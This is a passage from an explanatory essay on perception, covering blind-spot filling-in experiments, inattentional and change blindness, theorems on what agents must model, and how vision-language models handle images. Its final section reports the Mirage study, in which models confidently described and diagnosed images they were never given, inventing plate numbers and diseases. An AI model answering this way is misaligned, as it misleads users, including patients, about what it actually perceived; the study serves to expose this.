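The monkeys in these experiments were under anaesthetic, so the recordings can't show what a conscious animal sees. An experiment on people used the motion after-effect, in which a still pattern seems to drift the opposite way after someone has watched a moving one for a while. Motion that people only seemed to see in the blind spot of one eye produced this after-effect when they then looked with the other eye. Something in the brain must therefore have responded to motion at a place from which the first eye sent no signal.

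Revina and Maus (2020), in *Stronger perceptual filling-in of spatiotemporal information in the blind spot*, had 59 participants compare two bars of moving stripes and choose the one with more stripes in total, rather than asking them whether they saw anything in a gap in the stripes. If the brain continues the stripes through a gap, a bar with a gap should seem to contain more stripes than it shows. The effect was stronger when the gap was the blind spot than when the researchers covered or erased a section of the same size in the same part of the other eye's view.

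Ramachandran and Churchland have the better case on the empirical question, at least for simple colours, stripes and motion. Their evidence doesn't count against Dennett's point about the inner viewer, because neurons can respond as if stripes were present without anything looking at the neurons. It also leaves some doubt about the format of the brain's representation, because some of the neurons respond to areas that extend well beyond the blind spot. Their activity may indicate one long bar rather than a series of points along it.

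### Preferring the stripes that nobody saw

Even if the brain supplies the missing stripes, it could rely on them less than on stripes the eye detects. Ernst and Banks's observers relied less on sight when the picture was noisy, and in the blind spot there is no picture. *Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people discount what they see there.

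Participants looked at a cross while two striped discs appeared, one on each side. Some discs had stripes running all the way across, while others had a small inset in the middle with stripes at right angles to the rest. Participants had to choose the disc without an inset. They wore glasses that showed each disc to only one eye, so the researchers could put a disc's centre in the blind spot without moving the disc on the screen. For example, the centre of the left disc fell in the blind spot when the disc was shown to the left eye, but the whole disc was visible when it was shown to the right eye. The discs were 9.6 degrees wide and the insets 2.4 degrees, so an inset fitted easily inside the blind spot, and a broad ring of stripes remained visible around it.

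When one disc had a visible inset, participants chose the other 98.8 percent of the time. When both discs were in blind spots, or neither was, participants slightly preferred the left one. In the key trials, one disc was in a blind spot and the other was not, and both looked continuous. Only the disc in the blind spot could have a hidden inset, and sometimes it did. If it had one in a fifth of these trials, choosing it would be right four times in five, while choosing the fully visible disc would always be right. A participant who took account of the blind spot would therefore always choose the visible disc. Ehinger and colleagues expected participants either to do this or to choose each disc equally often.

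They found a preference for the disc in the blind spot. It was 15 percentage points, which means that an otherwise unbiased person would choose that disc about 65 times in 100. Four more experiments checked possible explanations:

| Experiment | People | Task: choose the disc | Preference for the blind-spot disc (points) | Same comparison at other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | without an inset | 15.0 | not tested |
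| 2 | 27 | without an inset | 12.5 | 6.6 above the blind spot |
| 3 | 24 | without an inset | 13.2 | 2.9 nearer the centre, 4.8 further out |
| 4 | 25 | with an inset | −7.7 | not tested |
| 5 | 24 | without an inset | 14.5 | 5.8 above the blind spot |

The second and third experiments show that people slightly prefer discs anywhere on the outer side of an eye's view, where the retina is more sensitive, and that the blind spot adds to this preference. The fourth rules out a simple liking for whatever appears in the blind spot, because participants who had to find the inset avoided the only disc that could have concealed one. In the fifth, the researchers tested whether people had learned that insets never appear in the blind spot. They also stopped showing visible insets at the outer position above it, and the preference there remained much weaker than in the blind spot.

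Ehinger and colleagues offer two explanations but say neither is established. The retina around the blind spot may send an unusually strong signal, which would make the stripes more vivid, though the control experiments count against this. Or, as predictive processing suggests, the brain may predict stripes in the gap and receive no signal that could produce an error, so the prediction seems unusually accurate.

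The paper's title overstates the results. Participants said which disc was continuous, not which they trusted more or thought more real. They may have chosen the stripes supplied by the brain because those look more even than stripes that reach it through a noisy retina. Either way, they failed to correct for the missing information. The sample was also selective, since the researchers recruited 175 people and analysed 100, because many failed a simple test of whether they could report insets reliably.

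### Dim light and hidden lines

A faint star often disappears when you look straight at it. The centre of the fovea has no rods, the receptors for dim light, so at night everyone has a second blind spot at the centre of their gaze. In *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*, Men and Schütz (2026) showed 18 people two striped discs, one after the other. Each disc appeared either straight ahead or 8 degrees to the left. Participants said whether the stripes of each disc were continuous, and then which of their two answers they were more confident about.

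In near darkness, participants described central discs with an inset as continuous 89 percent of the time. The result was almost the same in twilight, when the cones were active but a special projector made the stripes visible only to the rods. Across both conditions, participants were correct about 54 percent of central discs, barely better than guessing, and 92 percent of discs to the side. Yet when the disc to the side was continuous, they were more confident about the central one in 62 to 69 percent of comparisons. They showed no clear preference when the disc to the side had a visible inset.

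Men and Schütz suggest that people may carry over a habit from daylight, when the centre of the view is the most reliable part. That habit can't explain the preference at the blind spot, because both of Ehinger's discs were equally far from the centre. Men and Schütz also caution that their finding may not apply to ordinary twilight, when the same objects stimulate rods and cones together.

People do not trust everything that the brain completes. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026, *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*) showed 55 people lines whose middle section was visible, missing or hidden behind a white disc. A fourth kind matched the background colour and crossed two black discs, which makes people see a faint line continuing between the discs. Participants had to say whether the middle section ran along the line or across it. They could only guess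 unless that section was visible, and their guesses show how much the brain completed the line. They answered "across" 66 percent of the time for lines with a gap, 34 percent for hidden lines and 18 percent for the illusory ones.

The participants nevertheless knew which answers were guesses. When they compared two of their answers, they were more confident about the fully visible line over 90 percent of the time, whichever of the other three kinds of line they compared it with. They had no preference among those three. In another experiment, where people judged which way a line tilted, hiding the line's middle lowered their confidence even though it hardly affected their accuracy.

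Baykan and colleagues attribute the contrast to awareness of the gap. People can see that a white disc is covering something, but nothing marks the blind spot. An earlier finding of theirs counts against another explanation, that people overlook gaps caused by their own eyes but not gaps in the scene. Listeners who heard a tone through a burst of noise trusted the part that the noise might have masked as much as a tone they really heard, even though the noise came from outside them.

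The awareness has to concern the particular disc. Ehinger's participants knew that they had blind spots, since they repeatedly measured them by moving a flickering dot until it vanished, but they couldn't tell which disc had its centre in one. Under Baykan's explanation, marking that disc would have removed the preference for it.

### Does space shrink around the blind spot?

The INTREPID collaboration, whose theories Corcoran and colleagues compared, is using the blind spot to test three accounts of consciousness. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks, each with 32 people, for laboratories in Glasgow and Toronto. All three use shapes that stay clear of the blind spot's edge, so that the brain has no pattern to continue across it.

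In the first task, people see two pairs of dots and say which pair is closer together. One pair may have a dot on each side of the blind spot, about 9 degrees apart, while the other pair is above or below it. If the pair across the blind spot looks only as far apart as an 8.5-degree pair elsewhere, the person's experience is missing half a degree of space. In the second task, people adjust a circle in the middle of the screen until it looks as large as one that surrounds the blind spot. In the third, a dot jumps through four positions beside the blind spot, and people say which way its path curves. For comparison, people also do each task with the other eye.

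| Theory | Does space look smaller across the blind spot? | Are judgments less precise there? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Yes | Probably |
| Neurorepresentationalism | No, or slightly | No, or slightly |
| Active inference | No | Yes |

According to Tononi's integrated information theory, how a system's parts affect one another determines what its experience is like. Its proponents trace the feeling of spatial extent to a grid of connected neurons in the early visual cortex. Less cortex corresponds to the blind spot, so people should experience less space there. According to Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism, the brain works out distances by combining many sources of information, including the position of the eyes and head, so intact areas should make up for nearly all of the gap. On Friston's account, the brain estimates the layout of the scene, not of its own cortex.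 The estimate should be right on average but less precise at the blind spot, where the brain has less information.

Abbatecola and colleagues expected results by the end of 2025, but the collaboration does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Experiments in the 1990s found little or no distortion, but they were looking for the large effect that would occur if the brain joined the edges of the gap together, and they do not rule out a small one. None of the theorists specified how large the effect should be, so a slight shrinkage would be consistent with both Tononi's theory and Pennartz's. According to the protocol, a clear absence of shrinkage would count mainly against Tononi's.

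Damage to the brain may provide a stronger test. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception* (Haun, Monai and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 24 patients at each of two sites. Damage to the early visual cortex has left these patients blind in part of their visual field. Such patients often don't notice the loss at first. Dennett would say that their brains ignore the absence. Integrated information theory has a more radical explanation, that this part of visual space no longer exists for them. It therefore predicts that they will underestimate distances across the blind area.

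### Gorillas and swapped strangers

People see more than the eye delivers at the blind spot, but in other situations they seem to see much less. The best-known demonstration, the subject of New Philosopher's *The invisible gorilla*, is a film that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris used in 1999. While viewers count one team's basketball passes, someone in a gorilla suit walks in among the players, thumps their chest and walks off. About half the viewers say afterwards that they saw nothing unusual. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. Setionago (2026) reports in *Intelligence and personality traits do not predict inattentional blindness* that neither intelligence nor personality predicts who will miss things, so it doesn't seem to be a failing of particular kinds of people.

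Many researchers concluded that people don't consciously see what they don't attend to. Makaela Nartker, Chaz Firestone, Howard Egeth and Ian Phillips challenged this in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), which describes five experiments with more than 25,000 participants. The participants were busy with another visual task when an unexpected shape appeared. Those who said they had noticed nothing then answered a further question, such as which side the shape had been on or what colour it was. As a group they did better than chance, which they would not have done if they had taken in nothing. The researchers also showed some participants no extra shape, to find out how readily people say "yes" when there is nothing to notice, and found that people lean towards "no" when they are unsure.

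The usual question, "Did you notice anything?", therefore exaggerates the blindness, but the results don't establish that the participants consciously saw the shape. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects they insist they don't see, and Nartker's participants might likewise have had unconscious information about the shape. A few people who saw the shape clearly but didn't think it worth mentioning could also have raised the group average.

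Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between one moment and the next. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. The difference could be as large as an aeroplane's engine, and viewers often needed many alternations to find it. Without the blank, the change draws the viewer's attention. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tested change blindness outdoors in 1998. A stranger asked a pedestrian for directions, two men carrying a door walked between the two, and a different person took the stranger's place and continued the conversation. About half of the pedestrians didn't notice.

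To notice a change, a person must keep the earlier information, keep the later information and compare the two. Missing a change therefore doesn't show that the brain stores very little of a scene, although O'Regan and others drew that conclusion from such results. In a later version of the pedestrian experiment, an accomplice quietly took away a basketball the stranger was holding. Few people mentioned its disappearance, but when the researchers asked about a ball, some could describe its unusual colours. They had stored the information without comparing it with what they saw next.

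Expectation can also add whole objects. In an experiment that McMillan (2026) describes in *Scientists Studied Decades of Magic Tricks*, a magician pretended to make an object vanish without ever having held one. About a third of the participants reported seeing an object, often one like those in earlier tricks. They gave their reports afterwards and may have been misremembering or guessing, so this is weaker evidence about perception than the striped discs.

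These experiments are evidence against the idea that the brain keeps a detailed, up-to-date copy of the whole scene. They are consistent with Clark's suggestion that the brain often represents only what it needs for the next action. But the people who could describe the basketball, and those who could locate a shape they denied noticing, kept more than they reported, so the brain's model of the scene is less sparse than the first studies of change blindness suggested.

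### What direct realists can accept

Direct realists can accept most of this, since they never claimed that people perceive everything in front of them. Someone who misses the gorilla can still see the players. A person can also see the first stranger and then the second without seeing that they are different people, since seeing two things doesn't require comparing them. Phillips, the naive realist who wrote with French, also helped to show that people who miss things take in more than they report. Gibson's followers can add that the blind spot matters little outside the laboratory, because people normally use both eyes and move them several times a second.

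The filled-in stripes are harder for direct realists to account for. They can say that a person sees the disc by seeing the ring of stripes around the blind spot, just as people see a lemon by seeing its near side. But the person also seems to see stripes at the centre, and these look the same whether the disc has stripes, an inset or a hole there. The real centre makes no difference to the experience, so naive realists can't count it as a constituent. They have to treat this part of the experience as something like a small hallucination, even when it happens to match the disc. It occurs whenever a person looks at a patterned surface with one eye, whereas the perfect hallucinations philosophers usually argue from are hypothetical.

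The experiments don't refute the disjunctivist claim that seeing stripes and seeming to see them are different kinds of event. Ehinger's results even suggest that the two are not perfectly alike, since participants would have had no reason to prefer one disc if both had seemed exactly the same. But the direction of their preference is a difficulty for disjunctivists. French and Phillips suggested that someone who really sees a thing is in a position to know it. Ehinger's participants had one disc in full view, and if they were in a position to know this, they made no use of it.

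## What an agent can work out from its observations

Ehinger's participants could have found out which disc was continuous by moving their eyes, but the task required them to keep looking at the cross. Outside a laboratory, perceivers can look again from another angle, remember what they saw before and reason about both. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked out much of what any agent, living or built, can learn this way.

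### States, actions and observations

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes the problem in terms of states, actions and observations. A state is everything about the environment at one moment that matters to the problem. When the agent acts, the state changes according to fixed probabilities. The agent then receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the new state. An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations don't determine the environment's state.

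If a robot in an office building with many similar-looking corridors responded only to its latest observation, it would have to do the same thing in all of them. It does better if it keeps a belief state, which is a list of how probable each state is, given everything the robot has done and observed. If it calculates these probabilities correctly, it can forget its earlier actions and observations, because they would not help it judge any better where it is now.

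In a smaller example, a robot stands in a row of four squares. Square 3 is its goal and looks different, while the other three look the same. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. It starts in one of the three plain squares, tries to move east twice, and sees a plain square each time:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
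|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) divides this kind of calculation into a prediction and an update. The robot first predicts where the move will take it, which gives probabilities of 0.067 for square 1, 0.3 each for squares 2 and 4, and 0.333 for the goal. It then sees a plain square, which rules out the goal, so it divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667. The probability of square 4 becomes 0.3 / 0.667 = 0.45.

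The robot has worked out from three identical observations that it is probably in square 4. It could do this only because it already had a map and knew how reliable its motors were. An agent without such knowledge must first learn it from data, a process engineers call system identification.

### Environments that no agent can tell apart

Some uncertainty remains however long an agent explores. Suppose two environments would produce every sequence of observations with the same probability, whatever the agent did. Each possible first observation is then as likely in one environment as in the other. The agent can base its first action only on that observation, so each possible action is also as likely in one as in the other, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The agent is therefore just as likely to reach any given conclusion in either environment. More memory or intelligence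 wouldn't help, because the agent would still have only the same observations to work from.

Philosophers designed Hohwy's deceiver and a perfect lifelong simulation to meet this condition, but ordinary cases can meet it too. Suppose a vending machine has two buttons and tosses a coin before each press. In one model, you get a lemon on heads, whichever button you press. In another, you get a lemon on heads if you press the left button and on tails if you press the right. You can press only one button per toss, so in either model you get lemons at random half the time and can never find out whether the other button would have given you one.

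Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that even an agent that knows the exact probability of each result of each action can't, in general, work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### The lamp and the lens cap

Other possibilities look the same only until the agent does something. Suppose that a light sensor reads "dark" and that there are two possible reasons. Either the lamp is off and the lens is clear, which has a probability of 0.9, or the lamp is on but the lens has a cap over it, which has a probability of 0.1. Both make a dark reading certain, so after n dark readings the odds that the lamp is off are

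(0.9 × 1ⁿ) / (0.1 × 1ⁿ) = 9.

The odds are nine to one before the first reading and still nine to one after a million, so an agent that grew more confident with each reading would be making a mistake.

Now the agent tries to take off the cap. If there is one and it comes off, the sensor reads "light", and the agent knows that the lamp is on. If the attempt never fails to remove a cap, another dark reading proves that the lamp is off. If it fails one time in twenty, a dark reading raises the odds to

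0.9 / (0.1 × 0.05) = 180.

Watching is useless here only because the readings would be the same whether or not the sensor is capped. Suppose instead that stray light made a clear sensor read "light" once in a hundred times, while a capped one never did. A hundred dark readings in a row would then lower the odds that the sensor is clear from 9 to about 3.3 (9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), and an observer who kept watching would eventually find out about the cap.

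An agent's observations can leave more than one explanation open. If its light sensor were broken and always read "dark", the agent would conclude that a lamp was off even when it was on. It could check the sensor by shining a torch at the lens, but no test would help if a deceiver controlled every reading.

Gathering information usually has a cost, which the agent has to weigh against the value of what it might learn. In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent faces two doors. Opening one earns 10 points, but a tiger behind the other costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85 percent of the time. If it hears the tiger on the left, opening the right-hand door would earn

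0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

on average, so it should listen again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the probability rises to about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door earns about 6.7. An agent that acted only on its best guess, like Hoffman's "Truth" strategy, would open the door too soon.

Actions can also destroy information. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a theorem by Edward Moore, a pioneer of computing theory. He proved that there is a machine for which some experiment can tell apart any given pair of states, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. For example, suppose a machine's lamp is off and the machine is in state A, B or C. A red button turns on the lamp only if the machine is in A or C, and moves the machine from either of those states to the same new state. A green button turns on the lamp only if the machine is in C, and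 moves the machine from either A or B to the same new state. If you press red first and the lamp comes on, you can never find out whether the machine started in A or C. If you press green first and the lamp stays off, you can never find out whether the machine started in A or B.

### What competence requires

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by responding to what it senses, without an internal representation of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that is good at many multi-step goals must have such a representation.

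The setting is an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach, and with probabilities that never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "go to the belt, close the gripper, hold a lemon", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

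Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Richens and colleagues show that someone who only gives the agent goals and watches its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose that a robot's gripper secures a lemon with probability 0.9, and that the robot handles goals of up to 101 steps with a failure rate of 0.1. The error is then at most

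√( 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (100 × 0.9) ) = √0.002 ≈ 0.045,

so the estimate must lie between about 0.855 and 0.945.

The proof uses goals that amount to bets. We might ask the robot either to press a left-hand button and then secure the lemon in at most k of 50 attempts, or to press a right-hand button and then secure it in more than k. (This goal takes 101 steps, one for the button and two for each attempt.) A competent robot that expects about 45 successes will press the right-hand button when k is 35 and the left-hand one when k is 49. If we try every k, we will find that it switches at around 45, which implies a success rate of about 45/50, or 0.9. A robot couldn't choose well for every k unless its behaviour reflected how good its gripper was.

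The bound applies even to agents that often fail. If a robot succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 901 steps, it would still have to contain equally good information about its gripper. But the theorem doesn't require an agent to know about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error in the first case can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times P.

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that is good only at goals it must achieve in the next step. An agent therefore needs a model only for goals that take several steps. They tested their method on simple agents in a random environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee accurate estimates, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

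The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A large enough table of what to do in every situation would also satisfy it. This is weaker than having a world-model in the usual sense, but much more than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 established. People often cite that theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a good controller follows a fixed rule, which might be to do the same thing in every state.

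### Goals the agent can achieve without knowing it

No animal observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the theorem still holds when observation is partial. The new version also covers agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. (An agent that tossed a coin to choose between two bets would win at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing.) The new guarantee is weaker. For the robot with the gripper, the maximum error rises from 0.045 to about 0.085.

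The result holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent is effectively blind. This is because of the goals used in the proof. After choosing a button, the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has made all its attempts, and being able to tell states apart wouldn't improve its chances. Only the first choice takes skill, and to get it right for every k the agent must have information about P. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

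These goals are about hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. A blind robot might secure 45 lemons without receiving any sign that it had. The theorem fails if the goals are about observations instead. Suppose the robot observes nothing but darkness. It always achieves the goal "observe darkness" and can never achieve "observe light", so it needs no information about its gripper to do as well as any agent could. Cifuentes leaves open how much information an agent must contain if its goals are about observations and it can observe some differences but not all.

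The theorem also doesn't explain how a blind robot could get the right information. It couldn't learn the value of P from experience, because environments with different values would look the same to it. The information would have to come from a process that responds to the hidden states, such as an engineer who counts the lemons and rebuilds the robot accordingly. Natural selection is another such process, because an animal that has the sensations of eating but isn't eating will starve.

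Nayebi shows that if an agent does well at goals that concern its observations, its memory must distinguish situations that look the same but lead to different observations. For example, a robot stands in front of a closed cupboard after either putting a lemon inside or taking one out. The cupboard looks the same in both cases, but if the robot opens the door, it will see a lemon with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Before opening it, the robot bets on whether it will see a lemon. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it must bet on a lemon equally often in both. When the cases are equally common, it will win half of its bets, although it could have won 90 percent. Any robot that does much better than half must have a memory that distinguishes the cases.

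Such an agent must therefore keep track of what it would observe if it took different actions. This can be much less than the hidden state, since different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither makes unnecessary distinctions, their memories are the same except for labelling. Both results depend on the tests, because an agent doesn't need distinctions that no test requires. Similarly, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent competent across a limited range of tasks must have a partial model of the world.

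### Recovering hidden causes

An agent may predict its observations well but still be wrong about what causes them. Computer scientists call hidden causes identifiable if unlimited data would rule out all but one explanation of them, apart from trivial differences such as the choice of units.

Suppose that a camera's pictures depend on two hidden quantities, the brightness a of a lamp and the brightness b of a window, each measured from its average. Over many pictures, a and b vary independently, by the same amount, and each follows a bell curve. Now define two other quantities:

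c = (a + b) / √2

d = (a − b) / √2

Like a and b, c and d vary independently, by the same amount, and follow bell curves. A learner that took c and d to be the two causes could therefore predict the pictures as well as one that chose a and b, and no number of further pictures would provide evidence for one pair over the other.

If someone turns up the lamp, however, only a changes in the first description, while both c and d change in the second. A learner that knows the knob affects only one cause can reject c and d. Without that knowledge, it could suppose the knob affects both. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore requires a useful world-model to predict both which observations go together and how the environment changes when someone intervenes.

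*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner can recover hidden quantities, and their influences on one another, if it has data from interventions as well as passive data. Passive data alone aren't enough. The result holds when each intervention changes one quantity and cuts it off from its usual causes, and every quantity undergoes at least one intervention. The learner doesn't need to know which intervention changed which quantity. The proof assumes that the influences add up and that the random variation follows bell curves, but the quantities can produce the observations in almost any way.

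The learner recovers the quantities only up to relabelling and rescaling. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) explains that their order is arbitrary because nobody observes them, and that their scale is arbitrary too. If a learner doubles its value for the lamp's brightness and halves the effect of each unit on the picture, the picture stays the same. Buchholz and colleagues note that earlier work had shown that no method could do better in their setting.

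An agent learns less from an intervention that changes a quantity without cutting it off from its causes. In that case, Buchholz and colleagues can generally recover only which quantities lie upstream of which. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews related results in which each recovered quantity remains mixed with its direct causes. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), a learner can sometimes recover only whole groups of quantities. For instance, it might work out that three numbers together give a lemon's position without separating height from distance.

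Buchholz and colleagues tested their approach on computer-generated pictures of balls whose coordinates influenced one another. They trained a network to distinguish ordinary pictures from those made after an intervention. The coordinates it recovered had an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with the true ones, depending on the number of balls. A standard network trained without this comparison reached 0.19 to 0.31.

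Passive data can be enough if the learner can assume something else about the causes. Suppose the lamp and the window can each have any brightness from 0 to 10, in every combination. On a plot, the possible values of a and b fill a square. The possible values of c and d fill a diamond, so an extreme value of c can occur only with a middling value of d. A learner that assumes the true causes occur in every combination can therefore reject c and d without touching the lamp. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves a result based on this kind of assumption. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (2023) relies instead on grouping the observed variables.

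Buchholz's theorem also assumes that different hidden values never produce the same observation. It therefore applies to senses that scramble the causes but not to senses that merge them, as a camera does when two metamers (surfaces that reflect light differently) look the same under one lamp. An agent can sometimes tell the two apart by carrying them into daylight, because objects that match in one observation may differ in another.

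### What this supports in each view

Helmholtz thought that moving teaches people how things are arranged, and he called each movement an experiment. The lens cap and the lamp's knob show why movement is valuable, since an agent can act on them to get information that it couldn't get by watching. The theorems also support the claim that agents with many long-term goals need something like a model. They don't show that the brain uses a model when a person sees a lemon, so they support only part of the inference view.

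Gibson's followers can point out that the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply to agents with only immediate goals. A gannet may need no model to fold its wings when tau is low enough. But a bird that also has to find the fish, feed its chicks and return to the same cliff has goals with many steps, so the case for a model is much stronger. O'Regan and Noë describe a practical grasp of how movements change the signals, which is very close to what Nayebi shows an agent needs. Naive realists can accept all of this, because the theorems concern the information an agent contains, not whether the lemon is part of the experience.

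For Hoffman, the most important question is whether an animal's goals are about the world or about its percepts. If they are only about percepts, Cifuentes's blind robot shows that an agent can succeed as well as possible while containing no information about what lies behind them. But the evolutionary argument is about survival, which depends on what actually happens to the animal. Under the theorem's assumptions, an animal that survives by succeeding at many multi-step tasks must contain information about how its actions change the world. This strengthens the case that Berke and colleagues made with their simulations. Hoffman can reply that the information need not be in the percepts, and that it covers only what the animal's tasks require. Both points are fair, but neither supports the claim that selection removes information about the world.

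The identifiability results make the structure view precise. A learner that recovers hidden quantities up to relabelling and rescaling knows how many there are and which influence which, but nothing about what they are like in themselves. This is close to the knowledge Russell hoped for, and Newman's objection doesn't apply to it because the relations are causal. But the results also confirm Newman's suspicion that structure alone is not enough, because the learner must already know that each intervention changed only one thing, and it can't learn this from the pattern of its observations.

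## What artificial agents do with and without input

The theorems about what an agent can learn apply equally to animals and machines, so they don't imply that machines can know the world any better or worse than animals can. In practice, though, many machines have senses that people lack, and some very capable ones answer questions about pictures they were never given.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and text

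A digital camera comes closest to an eye. Its silicon chip responds to photons with more than about 1.1 eV, which includes infrared light up to about 1,100 nm. Manufacturers usually add a filter to block the infrared, which would make the colours in photographs look wrong. Red, green and blue filters give the chip three kinds of pixel, much as the eye has three kinds of cone. The camera therefore has metamers too, but not exactly the same ones as ours, so two fabrics that match in a shop may differ in a photograph.

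A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. If the echo takes a time t and light travels at speed c, the distance is ct/2, so a lemon 3 metres away returns the pulse after 20 billionths of a second. This lets a lidar distinguish a small lemon nearby from a large one further away, which a single still image can't do. Radar works in the same way with radio waves, which pass through fog, and it can also measure speed from the change in the echo's frequency. But these devices miss some differences that an eye can see. A simple lidar doesn't register whether a fruit is yellow or green, and a clean window may return no echo at all.

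A language model that takes only text receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000. If a text mentions a lemon, usually someone saw one, chose what to mention and typed it. Much is lost in this process, since "yellow" covers many shades and people rarely bother to write that a lemon was yellow. But text also includes tables of infrared spectra and radar measurements, so a model that learns from it can contain information about wavelengths the human eye can't detect.

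### How an image becomes tokens

Vision-language models accept pictures as well as words. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A network called a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a further step converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question as one sequence.

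In a common design from 2023, the software first shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels loses about 99 percent of its pixels before it reaches the encoder. A lemon 200 pixels wide in that photograph shrinks to 17 pixels, little more than the width of one patch, and the sticker on it becomes unreadable. Newer models accept much larger pictures, so they lose less at this stage.

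The encoder can lose more information. Developers often train encoders to match pictures with their captions, which does little to make them preserve what the captions leave out. Jenelle Feather and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can draw very different distinctions from people. They constructed images and sounds, called "model metamers", that produced nearly the same activity in a network as natural ones did. People often couldn't recognize them at all.

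Current models still read images imprecisely. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The best model answered 54.9 percent correctly. For a typical model, about a third of the errors came from misreading details of the image, such as a value on a curve. About a fifth came from giving a familiar answer that the image contradicted, an error that may resemble Gregory's hollow-mask illusion.

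### The Mirage study

A vision-language model can also run on words alone, so researchers can test what it does when a picture is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to satellite views. They sent the questions to leading models of the time without any images and didn't mention that there were none. They counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

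Every model tested produced mirages, descriptions of images it had not been given, in more than 60 percent of cases on average. The University of Virginia's *Mirage lesson plan* lists rates of 90.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

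Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. Gemini diagnosed diseases much more often than it reported normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most frequent diagnoses. The prompt falsely indicated that there was one attachment, but a model might receive nearly the same prompt if a patient's upload failed.

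The rates depend heavily on the prompt's wording. With an added instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. The companies' chat apps produced fewer mirages than the interfaces that programmers use, except when the prompt mentioned an attachment. The scoring was also broad, because GPT-5 judged the answers under instructions that counted an answer as a mirage if it showed no doubt, even if it didn't describe an image.

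The researchers then ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. This overstates how little the images mattered, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. On a microscopy test, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 percent with images and 43.8 percent without, so it kept 71 percent of its accuracy. But each question had five options, and random choices would score 20 percent. Of its accuracy above that level, the model kept

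(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) ≈ 57 percent.

To test how well a model could answer questions about images from the wording alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions, which would not help a patient.

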